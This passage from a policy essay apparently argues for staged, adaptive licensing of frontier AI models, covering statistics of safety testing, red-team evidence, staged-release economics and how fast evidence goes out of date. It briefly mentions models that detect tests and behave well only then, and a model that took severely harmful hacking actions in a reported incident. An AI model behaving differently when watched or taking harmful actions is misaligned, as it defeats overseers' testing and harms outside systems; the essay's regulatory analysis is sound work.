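Whether users have an alternative may matter as much as the factors in the table. Sarcoma patients could still take doxorubicin, and farmers could buy another insecticide, but families using Translarna had almost nothing else. AI looks promising on this point because most people who lose access to a model can switch to an older version or a competitor's.

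Eight hand-picked cases cannot establish any of this. Several are well documented only because they ended in a dispute, and the cases differ in so many ways that almost any explanation will fit a few of them.

Williams and Brown provide a partial check by describing examples of adaptive management that they consider successful. In Alaska's Denali National Park, staff visit the nest sites of golden eagles each breeding season, compare what they find with three models of how much hikers disturb the birds, and decide which sites to close to hikers the next year. Officials in Delaware Bay use a similar method to set the yearly catch of horseshoe crabs, whose eggs feed a migrating shorebird called the red knot. Like the mallard programme, both have a regular survey, a few rival models and a yearly decision. But Williams and Brown chose these examples as successes, so the examples cannot show how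 many failed programmes had the same features.

Williams and Brown also warn that managers often think a project is adaptive because it involves some monitoring. People could easily make this mistake with AI. Developers monitor their models all the time, but monitoring alone does not commit anyone to change a decision.

### What a clean record can show

Frontier AI should do well on speed, since a developer can run thousands of tests in a day. But the worst harms may be very rare, so a long series of tests without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

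Drug safety specialists deal with this problem using the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If researchers follow *n* patients and none has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that none of the *n* patients has the side effect is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so at any higher rate the researchers would probably have seen at least one case.

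Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times, independently, and sees no severe incident. The upper bound on the incident rate is then 3 in 10,000. If the public runs the model 100 million times a month, a rate at that bound would mean 30,000 severe incidents a month. The test result is also consistent with zero.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate failures at scale, and shows that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. One model, Gemma, failed to refuse in about 14% of its answers. A regulator would have to decide whether to count all of these as incidents or only the ones that gave real help.

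The developer would need 300 million clean runs, or three months of full public use, to bring the upper bound down to one incident a month. No test before release will be that large. A capped first release with ten million clean runs would get closer, reducing the bound to 30 incidents a month. But this assumes the developer would notice an incident. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, ten million runs with no detected incidents provide about as much evidence as one million fully monitored runs. The first users may also be unusually careful, especially if the developer has vetted them.

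In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates which claims a test can support. For a harm that occurs once in 100 runs, requiring 299 clean results keeps the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Better testers can help more than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe model misbehaved once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. But nobody knows how often a real team would break safe and unsafe models, and a team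 that breaks every model it tests would provide no evidence about which ones are dangerous.

Developers can also measure near misses. A prompt that a model usually refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of this for each test prompt, then used the highest values to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

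This method improves on counting failures, but only if the test prompts resemble what users will send. It worked for increases in scale of up to a thousandfold, and going from 10,000 tests to 100 million runs is a ten-thousandfold increase. It also doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it detects the test, its 10,000 clean results are not independent, and those after the first may add little evidence.

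### When a limited start is worth the delay

When a model is safe, limited release makes people who would benefit from it wait. A hypothetical example shows when the wait is worthwhile.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being harmful. Full release gains 100 in each of two periods if the model is safe, and loses 1,500 in total if it is harmful. The expected value of releasing it to everyone immediately is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,500 = 30.

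Alternatively, the regulator could cap access in the first period. A safe model would then gain only 20 in that period, and a harmful one would lose 75. Full release follows in the second period unless monitoring has detected the harm, which it does with probability *s* if the model is harmful. The expected value is

0.9 × (20 + 100) − 0.1 × 75 − 0.1 × (1 − *s*) × 1,500 = 100.5 − 150(1 − *s*).

Staged release beats immediate release only if *s*, the chance that monitoring finds the harm, is greater than 0.53, so finding it half the time would not quite justify the delay. With perfect detection, staging is worth 100.5, more than three times as much as immediate release. With no detection it is worth −49.5, and the regulator would do better to keep the model off the market.

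The result also depends on how dangerous the model seems at the start. If the chance of harm were 5%, immediate release would be better than staging even with perfect detection. At 20%, immediate release would be worse than a ban, and staging would be better than a ban only if *s* exceeded 0.73. Staging is easiest to justify when the regulator is close to undecided between releasing the model and banning it. If monitoring raised a false alarm for one safe model in ten, the expected value of staging would fall by another 9.

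Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar policy with a more general economic model. In it, the regulator either allows full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the trial's results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. They argue that the regulator should choose the size of the trial because a developer that bears little of the harm will start with more users than is best for society. A tax on the damage would not fully correct this, because an optimistic developer would underestimate how much tax it would owe.

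Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about its risks. They now cite Project Glasswing as an example of a firm doing so.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by using a technology from learning by waiting, since some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however many people use it. They recommend a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result when the developer knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper on the same subject, says the limit should change only when the regulator's belief about safety changes. By that rule, a rival's launch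 would not be a reason to raise it.

Staging can be useful even if nobody learns anything about the model, because it gives defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as a contest between attackers and defenders. In this model, early access for defenders beat immediate public release at every cost the paper examined. The benefit is mostly limited to hacking, because companies can patch software in weeks, while protecting people against a new virus takes much longer.

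### Evidence that goes out of date

*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) cites data from Vercel, a web hosting company, that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. Most of the AI traffic in Vercel's data went to models less than two months old. If use kept halving at that rate, only about 5% of a model's traffic would remain after six months. Vercel's customers build software and may switch models faster than hospitals or banks, but AI companies are releasing models quickly. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days.

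A confirmatory study that takes a year would therefore mostly describe models that people had stopped using. Williams and Brown discuss a similar problem in managing ecosystems, which climate change can alter while managers are still learning how they work. They suggest tracking what drives the change, looking for periods when the system is fairly stable, or planning for several possible futures. An AI regulator could try the first by recording how test results change from one version to the next.

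Evidence about one version of a model should tell the regulator something about the next, because developers often reuse training methods, safeguards and monitoring. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can pool evidence only from comparable products. Drug regulators can pool evidence because thousands of patients take the same molecule, whereas two versions of a model may differ in ways that nobody can describe precisely.

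How well evidence about one model carries over to the next probably depends on what it is about. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous should last, because its successors will usually be at least as capable. Anthropic relied on what earlier versions could do when it judged that Mythos 5.2 could help make known weapons. Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability becomes outdated much sooner, since the next version may have it. Behaviour is harder to predict, because it can improve or worsen between versions. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 hacking incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5 did, but a later change in training could make such actions more common again.

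Evidence about the developer may stay relevant longest. If a company missed an intrusion for seven months, or repeatedly underestimated what its models could do, a regulator should take this into account when assessing its next model. This is a reason to regulate the developer as well as the model. It also means a new version could start at a later stage of the licence if a short comparison showed that it was close to its predecessor, though the comparison would have to cover its abilities with new tools.

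### How much a withdrawal can undo

Switching off a hosted model is quick, but it does not undo what people have already done with it. Someone who used the model to steal data still has the data, and a rival that trained its own model on the hosted model's answers can keep using that copy.

A developer cannot limit the first stage of release once the model's weights are public. In the example, if the developer gives the weights to a small group and they leak to everyone, a harmful model causes a loss of 1,500 whatever the monitoring finds. The expected value is then 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −42, which is worse than immediate release.

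The stages would therefore have to come before the weights are published. A developer could host the model for several months and publish the weights only if the evidence was good. The regulator would also need separate tests of the model without its safeguards, since hosted use provides no evidence of how it behaves without them.

Internal use can cause harm outside the company, even though the users are the company's own staff and the company can stop it at any time. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal test. Theft is a further risk, because an unreleased model is still worth stealing, whereas a drug that never reaches the market, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, sits on a shelf with little danger that anyone will seize it and use it for something else. The licence should therefore start before wide internal use.

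### What a staged licence could look like

A licence for hosted models could combine the parts of these regimes that worked. The periods and numbers below are only illustrations.

It would begin with entry tests before the developer used the model widely inside the company. The developer would write down its predictions beforehand, as mallard managers do. Testers who did not depend on the developer for their next job would try to break the safeguards. The main weakness of such tests is that people test only for harms they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

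A model that passed would be released to perhaps 100 vetted organisations for 60 days, with a cap on the total number of runs. Prezista's licence also began narrowly and widened, and OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 started with about 20 customers. A cap limits the damage from common failures while the developer fixes them. But a capped release would probably miss a harm as rare as the vaccine's clots, and it would reveal little about how criminals would use the model, because the vetting is meant to keep them out. The regulator should therefore raise the cap in several steps and keep monitoring for harms after the last increase.

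Evidence deadlines would come next. The study would have to start before any outside user got access, because Makena's trial became much harder to fill once doctors were prescribing the drug. Someone would also have to check that the results arrive, which the EPA failed to do for years with foramsulfuron. The regulator would need its own access to the developer's logs, and staff who could read them. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer frontier AI companies to examine, so a few hundred people might be enough, but a few dozen probably would not. Even good studies on this timetable would miss slow harms, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on a model for their work.

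The licence would expire automatically, perhaps after six months. If the developer had not delivered its evidence, access would shrink to the previous stage. If the regulator was late, the cap would stay where it was, so neither side could gain by stalling. Translarna's ten years of renewals are the best argument for automatic expiry. Japan's conditional approvals for regenerative medicines already lapse by default, as American duck-hunting rules did until 2026. Expiry could remove a good model because of late paperwork, but that harms users less when they have alternatives.

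Finally, the licence would name events that trigger withdrawal, such as a confirmed break-in to an outside computer system, or a way around the safeguards that gives ordinary users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere. The developer would have to suspend the affected model within hours, and the regulator would have to give its evidence in writing within days. A short hearing would then decide only whether the trigger had occurred. The flubendiamide case shows the advantage of settling these terms beforehand. No list will cover every danger, so the regulator would also need an emergency power to act on unlisted ones, subject to a quick appeal.

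Adaptive licensing would fail to control some harms. The regulator could not recall weights that a foreign developer had published, and it would struggle with damage that many models cause together, since no single model would set off a trigger. The most serious gap is a catastrophe that occurs as the first incident, because the later stages would come too late and a clean set of tests cannot rule out such a rare event. To prevent one, the regulator would have to decide at entry whether the model has the ability to cause it. If the model does, or if nobody can tell, the regulator should not approve even limited use unless the safeguards would hold against someone determined to get around them.
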